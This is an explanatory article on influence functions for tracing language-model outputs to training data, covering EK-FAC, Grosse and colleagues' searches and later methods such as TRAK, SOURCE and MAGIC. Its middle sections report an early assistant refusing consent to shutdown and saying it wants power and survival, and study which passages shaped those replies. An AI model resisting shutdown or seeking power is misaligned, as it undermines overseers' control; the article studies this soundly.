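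4. For each layer, set the damping λ to a tenth of the average value in Λ.
5. For each query, compute the gradient of the log probability that the model gives to the completion after the prompt, and turn it into an IHVP.
6. Take the dot product of the IHVP with the gradient of each candidate training passage.

The fifth step uses the formula

Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_K) ÷ (Λ + λ) ] Q_Kᵀ

where the division is entry by entry. The product inside the brackets expresses the query's gradient in the paired directions, the division applies the inverse curvature, and the outer matrices convert the result back into ordinary weights. With the signs arranged so that a helpful passage scores above zero, a positive influence means that adding a copy of the passage to the training data would make the completion more likely.

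Steps 1 and 3 treat the tokens in a passage differently. K-FAC assumes that each example contributes one list of inputs and one list of output gradients to a layer, but a 512-token passage contributes 512 of each, and its gradient is the sum of the 512 products. If these terms were independent and averaged zero, the average square of their sum would be 512 times that of a single term. If they were identical, it would be 512², or 262,144, times that of a single term. Grosse and colleagues expected real directions to fall between these extremes. Values along directions that represent grammatical roles might vary independently from token to token, while values along those that represent a passage's topic would stay much the same throughout.

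Grosse and Martens had faced a similar problem with image networks, which apply the same weights at many positions. They handled it in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) by adding statistical assumptions. Grosse and colleagues were not sure such assumptions would hold for transformers, so they estimated K and S as if the tokens were independent, then computed Λ from the gradients of whole passages. The eigenvalues are therefore correct on average for the chosen directions, although the directions may be wrong.

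When λ is a tenth of the average curvature, damping reduces the estimated movement by only 9 per cent in a direction with average curvature, but by about 91 per cent where the curvature is a hundredth of the average. Most eigenvalues are close to zero, so λ is larger than the measured curvature in most directions. These directions all get nearly the same multiplier, 1/λ, so the curvature correction mainly shrinks the contribution of the few directions with high curvature.

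*Steering by Influence* (2026) similarly argues that the correction helps by favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model. Its method uses the same damped matrix, with the same PBRF interpretation, to choose data for steering a model through its internal activations.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) uses a fixed λ of 0.0001, rather than Grosse and colleagues' rule, for EK-FAC and the three methods it compares with EK-FAC. Scores computed under the two rules therefore approximate different PBRFs.

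### Memory

EK-FAC makes the inverse cheap but takes up a lot of memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the computer has to store Q_K with M² entries, Q_S with P² entries and Λ with MP entries. Relative to the layer's own MP weights, this comes to

(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1

A layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs needs three times as much memory as its weights. A layer with four times as many outputs as inputs needs 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25 times as much. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that is 21 million stored numbers for 4 million weights.

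For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each layer's inputs into two halves and ignoring the relationships between the halves, and doing the same with the outputs. This halves the storage for K, S and their eigenvectors, which lowers the storage factor from 5.25 to about 3.1. They tested the shortcut with five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, which is about 64 times smaller, and found only a slight loss of correlation with the full EK-FAC scores.

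The eigenvectors also take a lot of computation, which grows with M³ + P³, but they are computed only once per model. Each IHVP then needs only a few matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA needs a new run for every query. The 2025 multi-stage study used 10,000 batches of 32 sequences to fit EK-FAC and up to 10,000 steps with batches of the same size for LiSSA, so a long LiSSA run for one query processes about as much text as an EK-FAC fit that can be reused for every query.

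### The gradients of the training text

Even with an efficient IHVP, the sixth step still needs the gradient of every candidate passage. Computing gradients for a model's entire pretraining text takes about as much computation as training the model, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars. A separate search for each query would repeat that cost.

They first tried to choose the candidates with a text search. They used a variant of BM25, which scores a passage by the tokens it shares with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. If C is the number of passages and c the number that contain a given token, the token's weight is

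log( (C − c + 0.5) / (c + 0.5) + 1 )

In a set of 10 million passages, a token that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and one that appears in 1,000 has a weight of 9.2. This variant counts a token once, however often the passage repeats it. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring passages for each query and computed influence only for those.

This filter made the search feasible but biased the results. A passage that expresses a query's idea in different words has little chance of reaching the top 10,000, and such passages were among those that most interested the researchers. The filter also made queries hard to compare, since two queries might have different influential passages only because the text search selected different candidates. Grosse later called the approach unworkable for these reasons.

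He and his colleagues still used the filtered results to decide how much unfiltered text to search. They took the ten highest influence scores among the filtered passages and estimated how many random passages they would have to scan to find ten that scored at least as high. They based this estimate on a curve fitted to the largest scores in a scan of more than 5 million passages. For most queries the estimate was about 5 million, and they scanned at least 10 million to be safe. Ten million passages of 512 tokens contain about 5 billion tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining text. They acknowledged that they had probably missed some passages more influential than the ones they reported.

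Ten million gradients per query is still a lot of computation, so each gradient was reused for many queries. This is possible because a training passage's gradient does not depend on the query. With the inverse-Hessian-vector products (IHVPs) for many queries in memory, the computer can calculate a passage's gradient once, take its dot product with each IHVP, and discard it. But an IHVP has as many entries as the model has weights in the layers concerned, so only a handful fit in memory. Storing the training gradients on disk would not help, because loading them takes longer than recomputing them.

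Compressing the query gradients solved the memory problem. Before the curvature correction, a query's gradient for a layer is a table formed by adding up one product of two lists for each token, so 30 pairs of lists can exactly reproduce the table for a 30-token query. This is no longer true after EK-FAC's entry-by-entry division, but Grosse and colleagues found that 32 pairs (a "rank-32" approximation) still reproduced the corrected table very closely. For the layer with 4 million weights, 32 pairs take 160,000 numbers, or one twenty-fifth of the space. On the 52-billion-parameter model, influence scores from the compressed tables correlated highly with scores from the full ones.

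According to the paper, the compressed tables let hundreds of queries fit in memory. Grosse said in his talk that in practice the team ran about 50 queries at a time, which reduces the training-gradient computation per query by a factor of about 50.

Even with this saving, computing the training gradients took by far the largest share of the computation in most of Grosse and colleagues' experiments. An approximate nearest-neighbour index, which finds similar items without checking every one, would avoid scanning all the passages. They doubted that it would work well, because such an index usually relies on a few directions that matter much more than the others, and the curvature correction makes most directions roughly equally important.

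### Which layers and which tokens

Because the approximation ignores curvature between layers, the influence of a passage is a simple sum with one term for each layer. If q is the query's gradient and r the training passage's gradient, then apart from the sign

influence ≈ Σ_ℓ q_ℓᵀ (G_ℓ + λ_ℓI)⁻¹ r_ℓ

where ℓ runs over the layers. A researcher can read off how much each part of the network contributes, or search for passages that are influential through the middle layers alone. The exact matrix would also contain terms for pairs of layers, which belong to no single layer.

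The gradient of a passage is also a sum over its tokens, so each layer's term divides further into one number per token. This shows, for example, whether the influence of a long passage comes from a single sentence. But a token's number also reflects other tokens, because the layer's inputs at each position contain information from all the earlier tokens, and the gradient at its outputs contains information from the later ones. If attention gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may get a high score that is due to the words before it.

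The token scores are also offset by one position, because the update at each token comes from predicting the next. If a passage matters because it teaches the model to produce "George" after "President", the high score appears on "President". Grosse and colleagues warned that the signs of single-token scores were hard to interpret, and used the scores mainly to find the important part of a passage.

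They also devised a more exact measure, which asks how the passage's influence would change without a particular token. Each token appears once as something for the model to predict and again as part of the input for later predictions, so the measure treats these roles separately. Removing a token as a prediction means dropping its term from the passage's loss. To find the effect of this for every token at once, they move the model's parameters a tiny distance along the query's IHVP, a direction that makes the query's completion more likely. They then compare the log probability of each token in the passage before and after the move:

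influence of predicting token t ≈ [log p(t | earlier tokens, θ′) − log p(t | earlier tokens, θ)] / α

Here θ′ is the moved set of parameters and α is the size of the move. Predicting a token supports the query's completion if the move makes both more likely. Running the model forward once with each set of parameters is enough to score every predicted token in the passage. The measure for input tokens scales each token's internal representation up or down and needs two backward passes.

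Grosse and colleagues compared the measures on the prompt "Water is composed of" with the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". In the most influential passage, an article about hydrogen cars, the simple method gave a high score to the word "of". The new measures gave the highest scores to "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a prediction. They nevertheless used the simple method for most of their results.

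Passages whose influence came from only a few tokens often seemed unrelated to the query, so the researchers also used token scores to filter them out. For each passage, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the influence falls on one token and about 0.04 if it is spread evenly over 512. They marked passages with a ratio above two-thirds as spurious and normally left them out when presenting the most influential passage for a query, so the published examples look somewhat more sensible than the raw ranking. They did not know whether the marked passages were errors of the method or had a real influence that people could not recognize.

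### Comparison with the PBRF

To check accuracy, Grosse and colleagues compared three estimates with the PBRF: EK-FAC, LiSSA, and the dot product of the query's gradient with the training gradient, which is the influence formula without the curvature correction.

They began with small networks, for which they could compute the PBRF accurately by minimizing its objective until the parameters stopped changing. Two networks predicted the strength of concrete and the energy use of buildings, two classified MNIST and FashionMNIST images, and a ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They chose ten random test examples for each network. For each test example, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on its loss and computed Pearson's correlation between these estimates and the PBRF.

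On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the plain dot product did, and EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA. EK-FAC was also much faster than LiSSA when there were several queries, even counting the time to fit the approximation. The abstract describes the IHVP computation as orders of magnitude faster, while the conclusion claims a speedup of at least one order of magnitude.

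They then repeated the comparison on the 810-million-parameter language model, using five queries. They could not be confident of minimizing the PBRF objective accurately at this size, so they approximated the PBRF by training for many steps. The methods ranked in the same order, with EK-FAC close to LiSSA and both ahead of the dot product.

This is good evidence that replacing LiSSA with EK-FAC loses little accuracy, at least up to 810 million parameters. It is weaker evidence of accuracy on the passages a search returns, because the test used 500 randomly chosen examples, while a search reports the few highest scores among 10 million passages. A method could correlate well over random examples and still misorder the highest-scoring ones.

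In a less formal comparison on the same model, the researchers scored 100,000 random passages for a query that completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". Of the 50 passages that EK-FAC ranked highest, 36 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of the top 50 for the dot product. The dot product's top passage was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. Shared words are a crude standard of relevance, since a text search would find them without using the model, but the result suggests that the curvature correction removes many irrelevant passages from the top of the list.

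### The untested steps

Grosse and colleagues did not retrain any model without the passages they had found, because retraining was expensive and because they accepted Bae and colleagues' argument against using it as the standard. They stated that they had not examined how well the PBRF captures the effects of training that they ultimately wanted to understand.

They did not compare the estimates for the three larger models with the PBRF either. The compression test on the 52-billion-parameter model compared EK-FAC scores with slightly simplified EK-FAC scores, so it could not reveal an error in EK-FAC itself. The evidence that the scores for that model are accurate is therefore extrapolated from a model with less than a sixtieth as many parameters.

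The effect of leaving out the attention weights is also unknown. Grosse and colleagues thought they had probably missed some patterns of influence that pass through the parameters they held fixed. They also noted that, even with every parameter included, the method's linear approximation could not represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. An example is the formation of induction heads, attention circuits that copy a pattern from earlier in the text.

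Many of the queries came from conversations with an Anthropic assistant, a larger model than any of the four studied, which had been fine-tuned on human preferences after pretraining. The scores therefore describe which pretraining passages made a smaller pretrained model more likely to produce a response, and Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions would carry over to the full-sized model. They expected fine-tuning to be harder to analyse with this method because many different parameter settings fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Which one a model ends up with depends heavily on the optimizer, which the influence formula does not represent.

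## What the large-scale searches reported about language models

A language model that gives a striking answer might be copying a few passages of its training text, joining phrases from several, or applying patterns it learned from thousands of documents. Grosse and colleagues tried to tell these apart by searching the pretraining text of their four models for the passages that most raised the probability of particular completions. Some of their queries were sentences completed with a fact, and others contained code, arithmetic, a translation or a reply from Anthropic's assistant.

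### How influence is spread over the training text

A passage's score estimates how much the log probability of the whole completion would rise if the training data contained one more copy of that passage. A score of 1 multiplies the completion's probability by e, about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 raises it by about 10 per cent. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, from scans of more than 5 million passages. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1.

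These scores are small compared with the log probability of a long reply. If a model gives each of 60 tokens a probability of one half, the log probability of the reply is about −42, and a passage with a score of 0.1 accounts for about 1/420 of that. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the replies from many passages together rather than from one or a handful.

They also fitted curves to the 500 highest scores for each query. A power law, in which the share of passages scoring above x falls in proportion to x^−(α−1), fitted most queries better than the alternatives. For the query about shutting down the assistant, α was 2.28, so doubling the threshold divides the number of passages above it by about 2.4. (The formula printed in the paper has α where this one has α − 1, but only this version agrees with what the paper reports about standard deviations.)

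A tail this heavy has no finite standard deviation, and the highest score keeps rising as more text is searched. If the fit held beyond the text the researchers searched, ten times as much text would typically contain a top score about six times as high. The absence of scores above 1 therefore depends partly on how much text they searched. The fit is also uncertain, because a goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries, and a third fell exactly on the threshold for rejection.

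On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages carried between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This is a high concentration, but 1 per cent of 10 million passages is still 100,000. Grosse and colleagues called the measure very crude because it leaves out negative scores. They suspected that it understates the concentration, since passages that raise and lower the probability at random would largely cancel out, but the measure counts only the upward effects.

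### A request for consent to be shut down

The paper's leading example came from a conversation with an early version of Anthropic's assistant. A person told it that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It replied that it did not consent, enjoyed living and learning, and would like to continue for as long as possible.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passage was a history of the Anglican church in America after the Revolution. The second was a news article about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". The top ten also included spam comments about cannabis oil and an article on arsenic in Bangladeshi wells. These passages resemble the query in their wording. Phrases such as "continue existing" and "as long as" recur throughout the top 100, and the influence is usually concentrated on those words.

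For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010* in which the ship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew cannot stay with it. The second described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Others in the top ten included a script of chatbot replies to questions about emotions and a story about a digital assistant that refuses to unlock its owner's front door. Grosse and colleagues considered the desert passage a striking case of abstract generalization because it concerns a human's survival instinct rather than a machine's.

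The rest of that top ten fits the pattern less well. It includes a dialogue between geometric shapes, a story about a truck bought with a worthless voucher, and a polemic against United States counter-terrorism policy. The polemic contains the phrase "dependence on the continuation of", which closely matches the assistant's remark that its existence "depends on the continuation of this experiment". A story about aliens deciding whether to spare humanity contains the exact words "continue existing". Shared wording may therefore still have helped some passages reach the larger model's top ten.

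### Abstraction and model size

Grosse and colleagues found the same contrast between small and large models for many queries. The table describes example passages from their paper, with influence scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rejects a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules | Comment containing "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing safe goals for AI agents (0.126) |
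| Inflation is measured using the Consumer Price Index | Economics text that states this (0.122) | Economics quiz that states this (0.055) |
| Joke account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | Post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| Word problem about selling clips | Court document about the clips on an elevator cable (0.411) | Worked arithmetic about numbers of friends (0.081) |
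| Binary search code with uninformative variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search written in Java (0.015) |
| A superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times (0.910) | Article on machines that conceal their abilities (0.075) |
| The assistant says its goal is to gain power and survive | Advice on hacking game servers (0.229) | Article on machines that disable their off switches (0.088) |

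Simple factual queries are an exception, because even the smallest model's influential passages often contain the fact needed for the completion. The contrast between the smallest and largest models is clearest for the Bieber joke. The smallest model's top 50 passages all contain words from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 contain satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

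The scores are also lower at 52 billion parameters for every query in the table. One likely reason is that the small model assigns very low probability to replies written by a much larger assistant, so a single passage can raise that probability more. Grosse and colleagues did not test this, and scores from different models are hard to compare directly.

They tested generalization between languages with two queries, the one about being shut down and "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". At each model size they took the ten English passages with the most influence on each query, translated the query into Korean and Turkish, and measured the same passages' influence on the translations. This influence was negligible for the smallest model and rose gradually with size. We would expect this if larger models represent meaning in a form that languages share. But the test covers only two queries,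 and the smallest model's passages for the shutdown query were influential mainly because of their English wording, so little of their influence could carry over to a Korean translation.

### Which layers carry the influence

Grosse and colleagues took the 500 most influential passages for each of 50 queries on the largest model and averaged each layer's share of the influence over all 25,000 passages. The influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest.

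The layers with the most influence varied by query. For memorized quotations and simple facts, influence was concentrated in the upper layers, near the model's output. For arithmetic, code and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers. For queries in which the assistant played a dangerous AI, it was also mainly in the middle layers, with some in the lowest and highest layers. The smallest model showed roughly similar patterns, except that it had no clear pattern for arithmetic and code.

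Grosse and colleagues then ranked passages by their influence through each third of the network separately. For the query in which the assistant says it wants to "survive and thrive", the top passage for the upper layers was a management text about companies that "survive and thrive" in changing markets. The top passage for the middle layers was the article about machines that disable their off switches, and the top passage for the lower layers was a piece about fake video that contained the word "superintelligent". For the inflation query, the top middle-layer passage discussed trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence but did not mention the Consumer Price Index.

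These rankings reordered the 10,000 passages that had scored highest across the whole network, so they could have missed passages that mattered only in the middle layers. Even so, they suggest that computing influence through the last layer alone, a common way to save time, misses the most abstract matches.

### Copying and famous quotations

Grosse and colleagues checked many of the assistant's replies for copying by comparing them with passages selected by a text search, because a copied sentence would share many words with its source. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas through a paragraph.

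To check that the method could detect copying, they ran unfiltered searches using six well-known passages as queries, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. In every model they investigated, the top 100 passages for each query all contained text nearly identical to the query.

The absence of high scores in this check is only weak evidence against memorization. If a model already gives a sentence a probability near 1, another copy can hardly raise that probability, so a low score can mean that the model has learned the passage thoroughly. The top passage for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top passage for the Tolstoy quotation scored only 0.009, even though it was a book review that quotes the sentence in full. The stronger evidence is that Grosse and colleagues looked for matching text directly and did not find it, though they allowed that the models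 might have memorized passages in subtler ways.

### Facts stated in reverse order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that in influential passages for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the description of the office consistently came before the name. They tested this with invented facts, so that the models had to learn a new association. These included that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff and that a substance named gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium.

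In the Astrobia query, the prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion was the president's name. The researchers wrote many possible training sentences and estimated how much each would raise the probability of that name, without training on any of them.

Sentences that kept the meaning and put the name last had high influence, however they were worded. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and removing the name or using an irrelevant sentence brought it close to zero. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence was much lower but not zero. Deleting the description from this reversed sentence left the influence unchanged, so the remaining effect came from the name alone and not from the information about who held the office. Sentences about the invented substance showed the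 same pattern.

A language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it. The reversed sentence trains it to predict an office from a name, but the query requires predicting a name from an office. Grosse and colleagues suggested why learning one might not help with the other. The lower layers process the words the model has already read, while the upper layers produce the detailed prediction. These layers have separate weights, so an update that teaches the lower layers about Zorald Pfaff does not directly change how the upper layers predict his name.

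Translation showed a similar effect. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, the top 100 passages mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Grosse and colleagues reported that swapping the order reduced the influence at least tenfold. In the example they printed in full, the influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, compared with 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues noted that a model might still learn to reverse facts through larger changes during training, which influence estimates do not capture.

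Within weeks, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported evidence from actual training. Language models fine-tuned on invented statements of the form "A is B" could not then answer questions that required "B is A". In a test on real people, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they learn from training text. This is the best independent support for any of the findings about generalization, because it does not rely on influence functions.

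### Role-play

In three of the queries, the assistant played a misaligned AI: the refusal to be shut down, the paperclip plan, and the reply about gaining power. Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether such replies come from copying phrases, imitating the behavior of a type of character, or planning towards a goal.

For the largest model, the most influential passages for the paperclip plan and the reply about power were almost entirely articles about the dangers of advanced AI. Many of those for the paperclip plan discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The most influential was an essay about a video game on this theme. The second came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, which is unrelated to paperclips. Bostrom is also closely associated with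 the paperclip example, so the model may have linked subjects that the same people write and read about.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the replies came from imitation at a high level of abstraction, since they found no near-identical sentences in the training text. They regarded the results as only weak evidence against planning. If the model had worked out that a machine with a goal should avoid being switched off, the influential passages might have included some about complex plans, and none did. But a general ability to plan might have come from so many passages that no single one ranked highly.

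### Choosing and judging the examples

Grosse and colleagues chose the printed examples by reading the lists, and did not always choose the top passage. The passage about numbers of friends ranked second for its query, the Java binary search third, and the article on machines that conceal their abilities fourth. They disclosed this and printed several of the higher-ranked passages in an appendix.

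The appendix also lists six highly influential passages for each of seven queries at three model sizes, including those marked spurious because their influence came from only a few tokens. For the query about George Washington, the top passage at 52 billion parameters was an article about the television series *Doctor Who*, and only two of the six identified Washington as the first president. At 810 million parameters, four of the six mentioned him, so the smaller model's list looks more relevant for this query.

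Some scores for the smallest model are hard to believe. For a word problem about a babysitter's wages, a passage on German politics scored 9.924. Taken literally, this means that one more copy of that passage in the training data would make the worked answer about 20,000 times as likely. A linear estimate is unreliable for a change that large. The next five passages for this query were mostly unrelated computer code.

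Workers from the data-labelling firm Surge AI summarized these lists and described how each passage related to its query. Grosse and colleagues reported that the workers found most of the passages relevant. But the workers were told that the passages might have influenced the chatbot and asked to explain how, which would encourage them to find connections. One worker linked an article on photographers' use of light to a question about a bullet because both involve "shots". The workers saw no randomly chosen passages, so there is no baseline for how often they would have found a connection by chance.

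If influence changes this much between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, it may change again in the larger assistant that wrote many of the replies.

### Later evidence on reasoning, grammar and scale

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Ruis and colleagues, applied similar influence estimates to models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The researchers searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text for the documents that most influenced the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning questions. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For reasoning questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. They often showed how to solve such problems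 with a formula or code, and a document that helped with one question often helped with others of the same type.

This agrees with the worked solutions that Grosse and colleagues found for the word problem about clips, and it comes from a systematic comparison between two kinds of question. It also suggests a more specific sense of abstraction, in which a model can learn a procedure from documents that never mention the numbers in the question.

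Grosse and colleagues reported that influential passages merely shared words with the query for their smallest model, but they reported the opposite trend for the larger ones. Later papers sometimes cite the first result as their general finding. There is also evidence that influence goes beyond shared words in very small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 67 million parameters, a twelfth the size of Grosse and colleagues' smallest, on sentences from Wikipedia. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the agreement that makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves."

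For each pattern, they excluded the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting parameters without those 60,000. Across five starting points, accuracy on the pattern fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that shared vocabulary with the test sentences lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. The influential sentences had only 1.15 to 1.33 times the word overlap of the random ones, but met some of the structural conditions that define the pattern at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

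Two differences in method may explain why Dai and colleagues found so little dependence on shared words. Their queries compared pairs of almost identical sentences, so most effects of vocabulary would cancel out. They also divided each score by a measure of the size of the training sentence's own gradient, which keeps sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking. Grosse and colleagues made no such correction, which may be why a passage that repeats the word "paper" hundreds of times ranked highly. The scoring could also explain part of the apparent shallowness of their smallest model. The largest drops in accuracy came from patterns that the models had never learned well, so the results are weaker evidence about well-established grammar.

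Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) reported results that seem to conflict with the trend across model sizes. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, they found that the choice of training data generally has highly correlated effects on the predictions of small and large language models. If so, a developer could use a small model to learn how data would affect a large one.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. A correlation across many choices of data reflects the broad effect of adding or removing large amounts of text. Grosse and colleagues looked at only the few highest scores among 10 million passages, and two models could differ completely on those even if their scores agreed well on the rest. A small model may therefore be a reasonable guide to which kinds of data matter, but a poor guide to which particular passages a large model's answer depends on most.

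## Later methods judged by how well they predict retraining

A developer who plans to delete data and train again needs to predict the result of retraining, so neither the PBRF nor a short period of further training is the right target. Several groups have therefore returned to predicting retraining directly. To compare their methods, they needed a test that did not depend on the tiny effect of removing a single example.

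### The linear datamodeling score

The test grew out of a 2022 paper on datamodels by Ilyas and colleagues, which treated attribution as the problem of predicting a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method makes this prediction. Some researchers credit the score to that paper and others to the 2023 paper on TRAK, an attribution method developed by some of the same authors.

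To compute an LDS for one query, we draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing the same fraction of the examples, and train a model on each subset. The attribution method predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the missing examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and it is usually averaged over many queries.

The five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are enough for a small example. Let the query again be the loss on a new measurement of 5, which is 0.5 when θ = 4. The influence formula predicts that removing the numbers one at a time will change this loss by −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and +1.2. Adding these up gives predictions for four subsets:

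| Numbers removed | Predicted loss | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1 and 10 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 4 and 10 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two rows, so the LDS is 0.8. The linear estimate gets that order wrong because the loss is curved. Removing 1 and 2 moves the mean to 5.67, past the target of 5, but the linear estimate extrapolates a loss that keeps falling. The LDS ignores the size of the predictions, so neither the impossible negative losses nor the large error in the last row lowers the score.

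Leaving out 1 per cent of 50,000 images removes 500, so the LDS tests the sum of hundreds of scores. It is a poor check on whether the highest-ranked example is the most influential.

### Compressing the gradients

Gradients are too large to store, so TRAK multiplies each training example's gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This random projection roughly preserves dot products, which are needed to compute influence scores. TRAK averages its scores over several (k) trained models or checkpoints, so it must compute k gradients for every training example and every query.

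For a large layer, the random matrix itself becomes too big. Reducing a gradient with 4 million entries to 4,096 numbers takes a matrix with 16 billion entries. LoGra, by Choe and colleagues, avoids this by projecting the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs separately, using the same structure as K-FAC. If 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs are each reduced to 64 numbers, the compressed gradient is a 64 × 64 table, which also has 4,096 entries, but the two projection matrices have only 320,000 entries in total.

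Unlike the full gradients that Grosse and colleagues used, compressed gradients can stay on disk and serve every later query.

Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, ran LoGra on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and found that it had the best balance of speed and accuracy among the existing methods they tried. They defined accuracy as agreement with the similarity between gradients, over 800 training examples and 800 queries. A small text encoder they trained to imitate influence rankings was 35 times as fast as LoGra on the largest model but much less accurate on kinds of text it had not seen. Their results show that LoGra is practical at this size, but they did not test whether its scores predict retraining.

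### Following the run in segments

Compression speeds up the influence formula without changing what it approximates. SOURCE, published by Bae, Lin and colleagues in 2024, instead approximates the whole training run. Schioppa and colleagues' recursion for rₜ gives an example's effect through every training step, but it requires the Hessian at each one. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the Hessian and each example's gradient as constant within a segment.

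With constant values, the recursion can be solved in one go. Consider a single direction with curvature h, an example with gradient g, a learning rate η and a segment of K steps. Any change that the example has already caused shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηh)ᴷ, and the segment adds

−g · [1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] / h

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10 steps, this multiplies the gradient by 0.80 when the curvature is 0.5 and by 0.996 when it is 0.01. The undamped influence formula would multiply it by 2 and 100. The length of the segment limits the multiplier as damping would, but the limit comes from the training recipe.

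SOURCE needs checkpoints from training and a separate curvature approximation for each one it uses. The developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters, so outside researchers can apply SOURCE to their own fine-tuning of these models but not to the original pretraining.

### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative that SOURCE approximates. Training is a long sequence of calculations, and an example's weight enters at every step whose batch contains that example. Applying the chain rule backwards from the query gives the exact effect of a small change in any example's weight.

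For example, suppose a run has two steps, θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step trains on the measurement 2 and moves θ to 1, and the second trains on the measurement 4 and moves it to 2.5. Let the query be the final value of θ. The second step moved θ by 1.5, so the measurement 4 has a score of 1.5. The first step moved θ by 1, but the second step multiplies any earlier change by 1 − 0.5, so the measurement 2 has a score of 0.5.

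Both scores are exactly right for single deletions. Without the 4, training ends at θ = 1, and without the 2, it ends at θ = 2. But if we remove both, θ stays at 0, a fall of 2.5, while the scores add up to a predicted fall of 2. MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it still uses a linear approximation to predict large changes.

On a real network, the backward pass needs every intermediate state of the run in reverse order, and storing them all would take far too much space. REPLAY, an algorithm Engstrom and colleagues published in 2025, saves a few states and reconstructs the others by rerunning training from the nearest saved one. The number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In practice, one query takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on collecting demonstrations for imitation learning, uses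 the same procedure to estimate how each demonstration affects performance.

Ilyas and Engstrom first tested MAGIC on a ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. When they left out random sets of 1 per cent of the images, its LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Google's language model with about 2 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true ones, whereas those from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent.

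One condition for these high scores is that every run must use the same starting parameters and the same order of data. The task is then to predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Fixing these choices removes the retraining noise that no attribution method can predict. It may also widen MAGIC's lead, since the other methods estimate the average over many runs and cannot capture what is specific to one run.

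However, the scores describe only that run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that the ranking of training data may not carry over to another random seed. A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed would have to average the scores over several runs, each of which needs its own backward pass.

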